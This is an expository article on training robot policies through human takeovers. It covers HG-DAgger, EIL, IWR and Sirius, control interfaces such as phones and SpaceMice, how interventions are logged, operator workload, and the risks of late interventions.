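# Human takeover of learning robots: control interfaces, operator burden and the quality of intervention data

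## How an operator takes over a learning robot

Human takeover is a method of training robots. A person, the *operator*, watches a robot carry out a task by itself, takes the controls when it goes wrong, fixes the problem and then lets it carry on. The period under the operator's control is called a *takeover* or *intervention*. A computer records the operator's actions during this period, called *corrections*, and engineers use them to train the next version of the robot's software. Operators have used steering wheels, phones, desktop knobs, virtual-reality controllers, gloves and small copies of the robot's arm.

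Human takeover helps address a shortage of robot training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of the data robots learn from, that every hour of recording on a real robot requires hardware, an operator and a scene reset. They also list failures and recoveries among the kinds of data that remain scarce. A takeover supplies both, since it starts during or just before a failure and usually ends with the robot back on course.

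### Copying a person, and how the copy drifts

Training shapes a *policy*, a function that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles) into its next action, often a small movement of the gripper. Most of the policies in this field begin with *demonstrations*, whole tasks that a person performs by controlling the robot from start to finish. *Behavioural cloning* then fits the policy to them. If $s$ stands for what the robot senses, $a$ for the person's action and $D$ for the collection of recorded pairs, training looks for the settings $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$ that minimise

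$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between the policy's action and the person's.

This works well as long as the robot stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. In one task from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an arm has to push a coffee pod into the slot of a machine. Suppose that in every demonstration the pod stayed within 2 mm of the line to the slot, and that one slightly wrong output from the policy puts it 3 mm to the left. No demonstration contains that view, so the next output is a little worse and the pod is 5 mm off, then 9 mm. By now the camera images resemble nothing in the training data, and the pod hits the rim. The demonstrator could easily have corrected the error at 3 mm, but never had occasion to show how. The gap between the situations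 in the training data and those the policy reaches through its own errors is called *covariate shift*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. For a task of 600 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 360 mistakes per run, compared with 0.6 if errors did not lead to further errors. Errors compound less in many tasks, such as driving on a road wide enough to absorb small steering errors. The slot of a coffee machine is too narrow to absorb small errors in the same way.

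More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game from a human player's laps, and it fell off the track just as often however many laps they added. The laps were very similar and showed almost nothing about how to recover from mistakes. In a second game, the learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples of standing against an obstacle.

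### Labels after the fact

Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects data wherever the learner happens to go. The policy drives, and an expert labels each situation that came up with the action the expert would have taken. The policy then trains on the new pairs together with all the old ones, and the improved policy drives the next round. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart stopped falling off the track. In theory, mistakes now grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that the expert could get back on course within a few steps of an error.

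For the kart, a label was a single joystick value between −1 and 1. Labeling for a robot arm is far more demanding, because each label is a movement in six directions (three of translation, three of rotation). The expert has to guess at this movement and never finds out whether it would have worked, because the robot never makes it. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second task controlled at 20 Hz (20 actions per second) leaves the expert 600 situations to label per run.

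People are poor at labelling a robot's runs afterwards with the actions it should have taken. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student supplied one set of 60 demonstrations with a game controller, and another set of 20 demonstrations plus 40 robot runs that the student labelled afterwards, with a mouse, on half-speed video. Policies trained on the pure demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained on the mixed set about 40%. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot's own runs also wandered into situations that were harder to learn from. In a follow-up test of the labels alone, five of the students steered the robot and then tried to reproduce their own steering in the labelling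 tool. The correlation between the two was only 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) attribute the difficulty to missing feedback, because people steer well when they can feel the result. The general form of DAgger does let the expert act some of the time, using a weighted coin toss at every step to choose between the expert's action and the policy's. Kelly and colleagues object that this switching feels like lag in the steering, and that people change their behaviour to compensate. They instead let the expert take full control and keep it until they chose to give it back, and tried this on a car.

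### One takeover from start to finish

In the system of Mandlekar and colleagues, the operator watches the robot on a video stream in a web browser and controls it with a phone. Suppose the arm drifts left while carrying a coffee pod towards the machine. The operator may notice half a second late, which at 20 Hz adds ten more of the policy's bad actions to the record. Some training methods treat these *pre-intervention data* differently from the rest. The operator takes control by holding down a button on the phone, then moves the phone to guide the arm until the pod lines up with the slot. The operator can either finish the insertion by hand or release the button, which returns control to the policy, as soon as the arm is somewhere the policy can probably manage. The system stores the episode and marks who was in control at each step. After a batch of episodes, the engineers retrain the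 policy and start another round.

Retraining on corrections can make a robot worse at its ordinary task. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. One operator took over at moments close to the policy's own failures and steered the robot back to success, and the team trained the policy to imitate 2,320 of these recoveries. On a main test set of 240 failures not used in training, the retrained policy's recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a policy given the same amount of further training on old demonstrations. From ordinary starting positions, though, it succeeded 30.0 points less often than the *base policy*, the policy before any training on corrections. Mixing the old demonstrations back in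 cut that loss to 16.5 points, but under a stricter time limit the two versions lost about the same (33.2 points and 30.9). The tests from ordinary starts were exploratory and used a single base policy, but a loss of that size is reason enough to test a retrained robot on the ordinary task as well as on its failures. Two methods described later, IWR and Sirius, address what to keep from each episode and how heavily to weight the corrections.

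### Who decides when control changes hands

A short formula describes the arrangement. At each step the robot carries out

$$\pi(s) = g(s)\,\pi_H(s) + \bigl(1-g(s)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(s),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's action, $\pi_\theta$ the policy's, and the gate $g$ is either 1 or 0. With $g=1$ the human has full control, and with $g=0$ the policy does.

In *human-gated* control, the operator sets $g$. Kelly and colleagues describe the operator as having a private set of situations that seem safe and stepping in when the robot leaves it. The operator has to watch the whole time and react quickly. In *robot-gated* control, software monitors the robot and calls the operator when it detects trouble. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the camera images and the written instruction. The gate opens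 if progress drops sharply over a short window, as when the gripper loses an object, or stalls over a longer one, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the gate caught and the share of successful runs that it left alone. Because the gate can respond only after progress falls or stalls, the operator will often take over with the object already on the table, whereas an attentive human might have intervened as it was slipping.

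The timing of a takeover can also be set by neither the operator nor the robot. In *FailPoint-X*, an annotator marked the interval in which each failure began, and a random draw picked the frames where the operator started. This removes the operator's judgement about when to step in, which is useful for a benchmark. The method can't be used on a live robot because only a simulator can restore the same moment ten times.

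*Shared control* drops the all-or-nothing gate and blends the two actions. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) gives the executed action as

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}},$$

with a correction strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot is about to move 10 mm left, the user wants 10 mm right, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The arm moves 4 mm left. The user has reduced the error, yet the log now holds a "correction" that points the wrong way, because 70% of it is the robot's own action. For gentle steering this may be exactly what a user wants. As training data it is murkier than a full takeover.

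### From hand movement to robot movement

Under *rate control*, the position of the device sets the robot's speed. The SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists in six directions, usually works this way. *Control Architecture and experimental validation of a Novel Surgical Robotic Instrument* (2026) describes the typical behaviour, in which the instrument moves faster the further the knob is from its centre and stops when the knob returns there. A small dead zone around the centre keeps hand tremor from moving the instrument. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, use the same scheme to let people rescue a stalled laboratory robot. They multiply the knob's three translation readings by 0.1 and three rotation readings by 0.5, then send the results to the arm as velocities 500 times a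 second. They chose rate control because the knob's movements are not a scaled copy of the arm's.

A practical advantage of rate control for takeovers is that the knob rests at its centre whatever pose the robot is in, so the operator has nothing to line up before stepping in. But operators have to think in speeds, which is hardest for rotations. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues moved two of the three rotations from the knob to separate keys, and operators finished sooner and turned the arm less.

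Under *position control*, the robot's displacement follows the hand's. This is closer to ordinary reaching, but the hand runs out of room. The operator then has to *clutch*, which means disconnecting the device, bringing the hand back and reconnecting. *RubberEdge* (2008), a study of pointing devices for computers, notes the drawback that the pointer stands still in the meantime. Clutching can be frequent. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), 16 people steered a robotic instrument for eye surgery and went through a median of 29 press-and-release cycles per trial, connected for 0.7 seconds at a time and disconnected for 1.6. They probably spent some of the disconnected time looking and planning.

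Position control can use an absolute or a relative mapping. With an *absolute* mapping, the robot adopts the pose of the device. This suits a *leader arm*, a small copy of the robot arm that the operator moves by hand, but the robot lurches if the two arms are in different poses at takeover. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which such a mismatch caused abrupt jumps and left the robot performing worse after the takeover. Some leader arms have motors that keep them matched to the robot's pose while the policy is in control. A *relative* mapping, which the phone interface uses, avoids the problem because the robot copies only the hand's movement from the start of the takeover.

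Finally, the device needs a way to signal the takeover. The phone uses *hold-to-control*, in which the operator has control only while holding the button down. With a *toggle*, one action takes control and another gives it back, so the operator doesn't have to keep holding a button but can forget whether they or the policy has control. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a handle with a sensor that works as a dead man's switch, cutting off the user's commands when the user lets go. On the phone, letting go returns control to the policy, even if the operator loses grip while correcting the policy's failure.

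### What a takeover record has to contain

An invented log of the coffee-pod episode might look like this:

| Time (s) | Proposed action | Executed action | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.95 | 1 mm left | 1 mm left | policy |
| 12.00 | 1 mm left | 2 mm right | operator |
| 12.05 | 1 mm left | 2 mm right | operator |
| … | … | … | operator |
| 14.00 | 1 mm forward | 1 mm forward | policy |

One more entry closes the episode: pod inserted, with help.

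The log needs each of these fields. If it kept only the policy's proposals, training would reinforce the policy's errors. If it kept only the executed actions, nobody could tell how far the operator disagreed with the policy, and without the last column, nobody could tell the robot's mistakes from the human's corrections. Recording the proposals takes some extra work because the policy has to keep running while the operator drives. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) queries the policy on its usual schedule throughout the takeover and stores the unused outputs as "shadow" predictions.

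The outcome matters because operators step in for different reasons. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, note that pulling the arm back to protect something and showing the robot how to finish the task are different lessons, so they want the log to also record what triggered the takeover. They also insist that an episode with a takeover counts as assisted, even if the robot completes the last part alone. *Who Taught the Robot That?* goes further and logs the user's identity, the random seed of each training update and a copy of the policy from before the update, so that engineers can repeat the updates in order and reproduce the robot's current policy exactly.

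Logs should include failed attempts, because the successes alone understate the work. In *FailPoint-X*, Li and colleagues kept all 2,823 attempts, 2,400 of which became accepted recoveries. The median accepted recovery lasted 15.9 seconds, but active control took 14.0 hours in total, or about 21 seconds per accepted recovery. Marking the failures took another 5.4 hours.

### Rewards and critics

Some of the systems in later sections learn from results as well as from copying. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot receives a number at each step, the *reward*, for instance 1 when the pod is in and 0 otherwise. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* gives the expected return from a situation $s$ or, in the form $Q(s,a)$, from taking action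 $a$ in that situation. The system learns an estimate of this function, called the *critic*. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, points out that cloning needs no reward and spares the robot the risks of exploring. However, a critic can learn from failed runs, and it can rank an operator's action below the policy's when the operator did worse. Its estimates can also be badly wrong. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) warns that a search for the action with the highest $Q$ tends to find actions unlike any in the data, whose return the critic overestimates. In *FailPoint-X*, adding a critic and the failed runs changed recovery by 1.5 points over plain cloning, too little to establish a gain.

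### Measuring the operator's work

The usual measure of how much help a robot needs is the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps during which the operator controls the robot. In the invented log, the operator drives from 12.00 to 14.00 seconds, which is 40 steps. If the whole task lasts 30 seconds, that is 40 out of 600, or about 7%. Gao and colleagues caution that a falling rate is little evidence of progress if failures rise at the same time. The rate would also fall if the operator stopped bothering to intervene. It also leaves out attention, though the operator in this example had to watch the robot for all 30 seconds.

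Researchers mostly measure the strain on operators by asking them about it. The NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Its "raw" version uses the six ratings without weighting them by importance. An interface can rate better on some scales and worse on others, which is a good reason to report each scale separately. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a virtual-reality controller with a SpaceMouse. People rated the virtual-reality controller better on every scale except physical demand, probably because they had to hold it up the whole time.

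## HG-DAgger: retaking the wheel of a learning car

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) is the starting point for much of the later work on takeover. Kelly and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to teach a car to weave between stationary cars. An earlier method, Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy (2009), already let a person correct the robot at any time, but the robot could also ask for help when its confidence fell. In HG-DAgger, only the operator decides when control changes hands. Researchers still use the method as a baseline on both robot arms and humanoids.

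### Why a wheel that works half the time spoils the labels

At each step, DAgger executes the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's action otherwise. At $\beta=0$ the expert's steering has no effect on the car, and at $\beta=1$ the method is plain behavioural cloning. Engineers usually start with a high $\beta$ and lower it over training. When Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger for comparison, they started at 0.85 and multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the car executed the expert's action on only about 44% of steps.

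Kelly and colleagues call the resulting feeling of delay *perceived actuator lag*. Suppose the car needs 5° of left steering and the policy would go straight. The driver turns the wheel 5°, but the car gets only 2.2° on average over the steps. So the driver turns the wheel to 11°, and the car follows the right line. DAgger stores 11° as the correct action. A policy that learns this label will steer more than twice as far as it should once it controls every step.

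Kelly and colleagues cite aviation research that offers some support for the idea. Pilots who know that an automatic system is altering their inputs often respond more strongly to compensate, and pilot and system end up working against each other. Apart from psychology, switching itself can cause instability, even between two controllers that are each stable, if control passes between them in the wrong pattern.

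A higher $\beta$ would give the driver a better feel for the car but would also bring back covariate shift, because the policy would drive too rarely to make many of its own mistakes. Nobody knows the right value in advance, and searching for it on a real car is slow and possibly dangerous. HG-DAgger avoids the search by replacing the coin toss with uninterrupted control. Participants in the labelling study by Laskey and colleagues worked from videos, so that study is not evidence about lag.

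### The wheel, the button and the safety driver

The test car was a full-size MG GS, but the two-lane road and the obstacles existed only in simulation. The obstacles stood about 30 m apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. A safety driver monitored the real car at all times. A second person, who could see the simulated road, had an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. This operator turned the wheel to take control and pressed a button to return it.

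The operator takes control by turning the wheel, which most drivers would do in an emergency anyway, so they lose no time looking for a switch. Returning control takes a separate, deliberate act, so the operator can stop steering for a moment without giving up control. With the phone interface described earlier, relaxing a thumb is enough to return control to the policy.

*I3L* (2026) uses a similar arrangement on a real robot arm. The operator takes control immediately with a touch or a command from a small game controller. When the operator lets go, the arm waits for the policy to make a new plan from the corrected position, since any plan from before the takeover is out of date.

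### Training, and a measure of doubt

Kelly and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 10,000 of the expert's actions. The policy received seven numbers (the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to both lane edges, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane) and output a steering angle and a speed. They then ran five rounds of driving, takeovers and retraining, adding only the operator's corrections to the training data. Each round added about 2,000 corrections, except the last, which added fewer because the policy seldom needed help by then.

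The method also tries to learn when the policy is out of its depth. The policy is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that tend to agree in familiar situations and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of their outputs, the *doubt* is

$$d=\lVert \mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2 .$$

With two outputs, doubt is the square root of the sum of the squared variances. For example, variances of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed give a doubt of 0.05.

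The computer logs the doubt each time the operator takes over. After training, the threshold $\tau$ is the mean of the last 25% of these entries, which come from policies close to the final one. The threshold does not affect who drives during training, but Kelly and colleagues suggest that a finished car could use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

To test the threshold, they started simulated cars in similar positions on either side of it. Cars that started below the threshold had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 for cars that started above it. Doubt therefore predicts collisions and road departures, at least on this road. But $\tau$ is a flawed safety limit because it is an average, so some takeovers happened at lower doubt, in situations that the threshold would class as safe. It also depends on how quickly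 the operator reacts, since the log records the doubt when the operator turns the wheel, which may be some time after the danger began.

### What the driving tests found

In simulation, on eight fixed obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, measured by both collisions and road departures. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag was corrupting the labels by then, because $\beta$ had fallen, but they measured neither the lag nor label quality. The falling $\beta$ also let an unfinished policy do more of the driving, which changes the situations that enter the data and could destabilize training even if every label were correct. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing drivers the same situations and varying only how often the wheel works.

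The comparison also counts labels but not the operator's time. A DAgger expert labels every step, but an HG-DAgger operator has to keep watching while the policy drives well and produces no labels during that time. Collecting the same 2,000 labels therefore takes longer with HG-DAgger, and the time increases as the policy improves.

On the real car, each method drove five fixed layouts. These are the totals for the first 5,000 samples, which for cloning and DAgger works out at about a kilometre of driving each:

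| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column is the Bhattacharyya distance between the distributions of the policy's and the human driver's steering angles, which is 0 if the two are identical. HG-DAgger did best on every measure, but it had only one fewer collision and one fewer departure than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too few for firm statistical conclusions and treat the result as a reason for further tests, so the simulation is better evidence that the method works.

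### When the operator is too slow

HG-DAgger relies on the operator for safety during training. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues say that it does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. The starting speeds in their simulated safety test were forgiving, at no more than 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, a car travels 5 m of a 30 m gap during a one-second reaction, while at a motorway speed of 30 m/s it would cover the whole gap.

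Operators can fail through inattention as well as slow reflexes. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with an operator at the wheel. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, the car's sensors detected the woman about six seconds before impact. But emergency braking was disabled while the computer was driving, and the system could not alert the operator, who began steering less than a second before impact and braked only afterward. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators found an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and that this one had been glancing away from the road for 34% of the trip. They also faulted Uber's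 decision to remove a second operator from its test cars, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, used two people, one to teach the car and one to guard it.

Late takeovers make worse training data even when nobody gets hurt. If the operator always steps in just before the car hits a tree, the corrections show how to swerve around trees but include little about staying on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how much error the expert tolerated before stepping in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

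### Learning from the moments without a takeover

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the stretches in which the operator watches without intervening. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that also uses these stretches, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL assumes that the operator has some standard of "good enough" driving and steps in as soon as the car falls below it. It therefore treats actions that the operator lets pass as acceptable and those just before a takeover as bad.

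EIL turns this into constraints on a value function $Q(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is a cost, so lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. With $B$ as the boundary between good and bad, training looks for a $Q$ that satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{for actions the operator let pass,}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{for actions just before a takeover,}\\
Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') && \text{for each correction } a \text{ and every other action } a'.
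\end{aligned}
$$

Training penalises each violation by its size. With $B=0$, an action that the operator allowed but that scores 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3. Without the constraints on its own actions, the policy would learn only by copying corrections, which is how Spencer and colleagues characterise HG-DAgger. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a longer version of the paper, explains that $Q$ is a score that only has to separate good actions from bad. Unlike an ordinary value function, it does not predict future reward, because the task supplies none.

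The longer paper also gives an example in which copying corrections fails. At a fork, only the left turn leads to trouble. Whenever the learner turns left, the expert takes over and shows the best way out. A learner that copies only these corrections can reproduce the way out perfectly and still turn left every time, since no correction covers the fork. The example is valid but a little unfair to HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues ran it, because their training data kept the 10,000 original actions, and an expert's ordinary driving would include the right turn.

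Spencer and colleagues tested HG-DAgger and EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner. The policy chose among 64 short paths, each 15 steps or about 3 m long, and the team marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. With HG-DAgger, the car learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. With EIL, it needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. With cloning, it had still not learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 steps of human driving.

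EIL was therefore slower on the real car, although it had needed less data than HG-DAgger in simulation. But it drove more smoothly, with a jerky-steering score of 0.0135 after 24 rounds, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's rougher driving to its data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries from which the car learned to weave. Both methods had started from a single demonstration, so HG-DAgger had very little ordinary driving to balance the recoveries. HG-DAgger did keep slightly further from obstacles, though, averaging 0.44 m against EIL's 0.40 m.

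### How far to trust the operator's silence

EIL depends more on timing than HG-DAgger does. If the operator is late, the original mistake may fall outside the stretch marked as bad, and EIL then learns it as good driving. Zhu and colleagues saw this with human experts in a simple driving simulator. On a busy highway, every EIL run ended early in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger runs. On a roundabout and at an intersection, however, EIL's runs ended early slightly less often than HG-DAgger's. The experts were late partly because the researchers had asked them to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. They also sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

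Zhu and colleagues address this by having the operator rate how late each takeover came, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The ratings allow comparisons between stretches of driving. A stretch where a tolerant operator took over must contain more error than one that an equally strict or stricter operator let pass. A cost function trained on these comparisons cut the share of highway runs that ended early to 34%, or to 50% without some additional unsupervised runs.

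A cruder correction is to move the start of each takeover back in time. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, for a cruise control that learns a driver's preferred speed on a particular road. They extend each pedal press backwards by half its length, up to three seconds' driving, so a press from 100 m to 140 m along the road would count from 80 m. They then average the driver's speed with the system's original speed, because they assume drivers overreact. In a simulator study with 43 people, drivers used the pedals 22% of the time with the ordinary system and 12% with the learning one. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so practice may account for part of the drop. The system also learned from accidental presses, and some drivers found the effects irritating to undo.

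Even when an operator is perfectly alert, the absence of an intervention may carry little information. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a supervisor who stops a lunar lander only if it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained purely to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. EIL has some protection against this because it also copies what the operator does after taking over. The simulated supervisor could only press stop, so Pronovost and colleagues instead penalised the new policy for straying from the base policy, which already had some ability to land. The retrained lander came down safely.

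## IWR and Sirius: weighting corrections made by phone and SpaceMouse

HG-DAgger does not learn from the actions the policy takes on its own. EIL does, but only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as the small car's 64 paths, whereas a robot arm moves continuously. Two later methods avoid this limit by changing how much each recorded action counts in ordinary behavioural cloning. Mandlekar and colleagues introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) in 2020, using a phone as the controller. Sirius, introduced in 2022, used a SpaceMouse and added a rule for the robot's actions just before a takeover.

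### Bottlenecks

Mandlekar and colleagues use *bottlenecks* to mean the parts of a task where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress. In their threading task, an arm picks up a wooden rod and inserts it into a ring, which shifts if the rod bumps it. The grasp and the insertion are both bottlenecks. In the coffee-machine task, the bottlenecks are grasping the pod, inserting it into the machine's slot and closing the lid. Between bottlenecks, the arm can drift a little without harm.

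Policies trained on demonstrations fail mostly at bottlenecks, so Mandlekar and colleagues expect operators to take over mostly when the robot has trouble entering one and to hand back control once it is through. If operators do this, the timing of a takeover marks where the bottleneck is, and their actions show how to get through it. Mandlekar and colleagues do not report how many takeovers began near a bottleneck, so the support for this idea comes from how well the trained policies work.

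Mandlekar and colleagues built their interface by extending RoboTurk, a platform on which people control robots over the internet. The operator holds down one button on the phone to take control and can use another to pause the policy while deciding whether to take over. The simulated robot ran on remote servers, so operators needed only a phone and a web browser. The interface was meant for crowdsourcing, which a phone suits better than a SpaceMouse because few people own a SpaceMouse.

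### Counting each correction nine times

Retraining on corrections can change what the policy does everywhere else. Suppose the policy always brings the coffee pod to the machine from the left, and every correction starts from that side. If training leaves out the policy's own approach, the next version may come from the right and make new mistakes in places that no correction covers. IWR therefore keeps the robot's own actions in the training data. Copying them teaches the policy nothing new, but it helps the next version reach the places where the corrections apply.

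The difficulty is that the robot's actions far outnumber the corrections. IWR compensates by drawing equal numbers of both during training. If $D_H$ holds the operator's samples and $D_R$ the robot's, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_H}\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_R}\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2 .$$

This has the same effect as giving each human sample a weight of

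$$\alpha=\frac{|D_R|}{|D_H|}$$

and each robot sample a weight of 1. With 9,000 robot samples and 1,000 human ones, $\alpha$ is 9, so each human sample counts nine times. If training drew from one common pool, a batch of 100 would contain about 90 robot samples and 10 human ones. IWR draws 50 of each.

Mandlekar and colleagues connect this rule to reinforcement learning. Let $\tau$ stand for a complete run, $R(\tau)$ for its return, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces it, and $q(\tau)$ for the distribution of runs in the training data. If returns are positive, then for any $q$,

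$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[R(\tau)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q[\log R(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\theta),$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the data differ from the policy's own runs. Raising the right-hand side raises a lower limit on the policy's expected return. The operator and the training process take turns doing this. While the policy stays fixed, the operator improves $q$ by turning failing runs into successful ones. Training then holds $q$ fixed and fits the policy to it, which amounts to behavioural cloning.

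The KL term favours data close to what the policy already does, which is a reason to keep the robot's actions. Mandlekar and colleagues chose an even split between human and robot samples because it worked well on all their datasets without further tuning, not because the KL term implies it.

### Threading a ring and loading a coffee machine

Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and a policy trained on them, then went through three rounds of takeovers and retraining. A round ended when the operator had added about a third as many samples as the initial demonstrations contained. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of extra full demonstrations, so every method received about the same amount of human control.

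The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All samples pooled, no weighting | 74.7 | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

The pooled version used the same kinds of data as IWR without the even split and did no better than HG-DAgger, so keeping the robot's actions was not enough by itself. IWR also needed less human data. On the threading task, it reached 84.0% after one round, more than the policy trained on all the extra demonstrations. HG-DAgger did not improve in its first round (57.3%).

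The coffee-machine results varied more, with standard deviations of 8 to 10 points for every method except the base policy, but IWR led HG-DAgger by about 18 points. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best saved version from each training run.

IWR might have won simply because it had better data. Its policies were better after the first round, so its operators were correcting better robots from then on. Mandlekar and colleagues checked this by training every method on the final dataset that each of the others had collected. The threading results, again in per cent, were:

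| Trained with | On HG-DAgger's data | On the pooled method's data | On IWR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Pooling | 80.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| IWR | 87.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

IWR did as well on HG-DAgger's data as on its own. HG-DAgger improved by 6 points when it trained on IWR's data, so data quality made some difference, but HG-DAgger still scored lower than IWR. The result was even clearer on the coffee machine task, where IWR scored 85.6% on HG-DAgger's data and HG-DAgger scored 71.6% on IWR's. Most of IWR's advantage therefore comes from its learning rule. An engineer with old takeover recordings could probably get a better policy just by reweighting them, if the recordings include the robot's own actions.

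In another test, one operator collected all the corrections in a single large round, working only with the base policy, to see whether multiple rounds were necessary. Success on the threading task hardly changed, but on the coffee machine task it was about 7% lower. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that a longer task with more bottlenecks can fail in more ways, and that running one policy will not reveal them all.

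All of this took place in simulation because COVID restrictions kept the team away from its robot arms. The policies also received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. The results therefore don't show how well phone corrections would work on a real arm, where the policy has to locate the slot from camera images.

More recent work does support using corrections on real robots. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested a robot-gated system on nine tasks with a two-armed robot and leader arms. The policies improved with much less operator control than extra full demonstrations would have taken. The system also gives new corrections a fixed share of the training samples, but keeps only the operator's part of each new run.

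### Learning on the job with a SpaceMouse

Sirius, described by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) in *Robot Learning on the Job*, is a system for robots that are already at work. The robot carries out its task while an operator watches and fixes whatever goes wrong. At the same time, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far, and the new policy replaces the old one at the end of each round. Because the operator rescues every failing run, the human and the robot together complete the task every time, even while the policy is still poor. Liu and colleagues chose human-gated control for this reason, rather than rely on software to notice every failure.

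Sirius uses a SpaceMouse, chosen to be intuitive and to switch control immediately in both directions. The paper does not compare it with other devices. The operator can pause the robot with a button, and returns control by no longer moving the knob.

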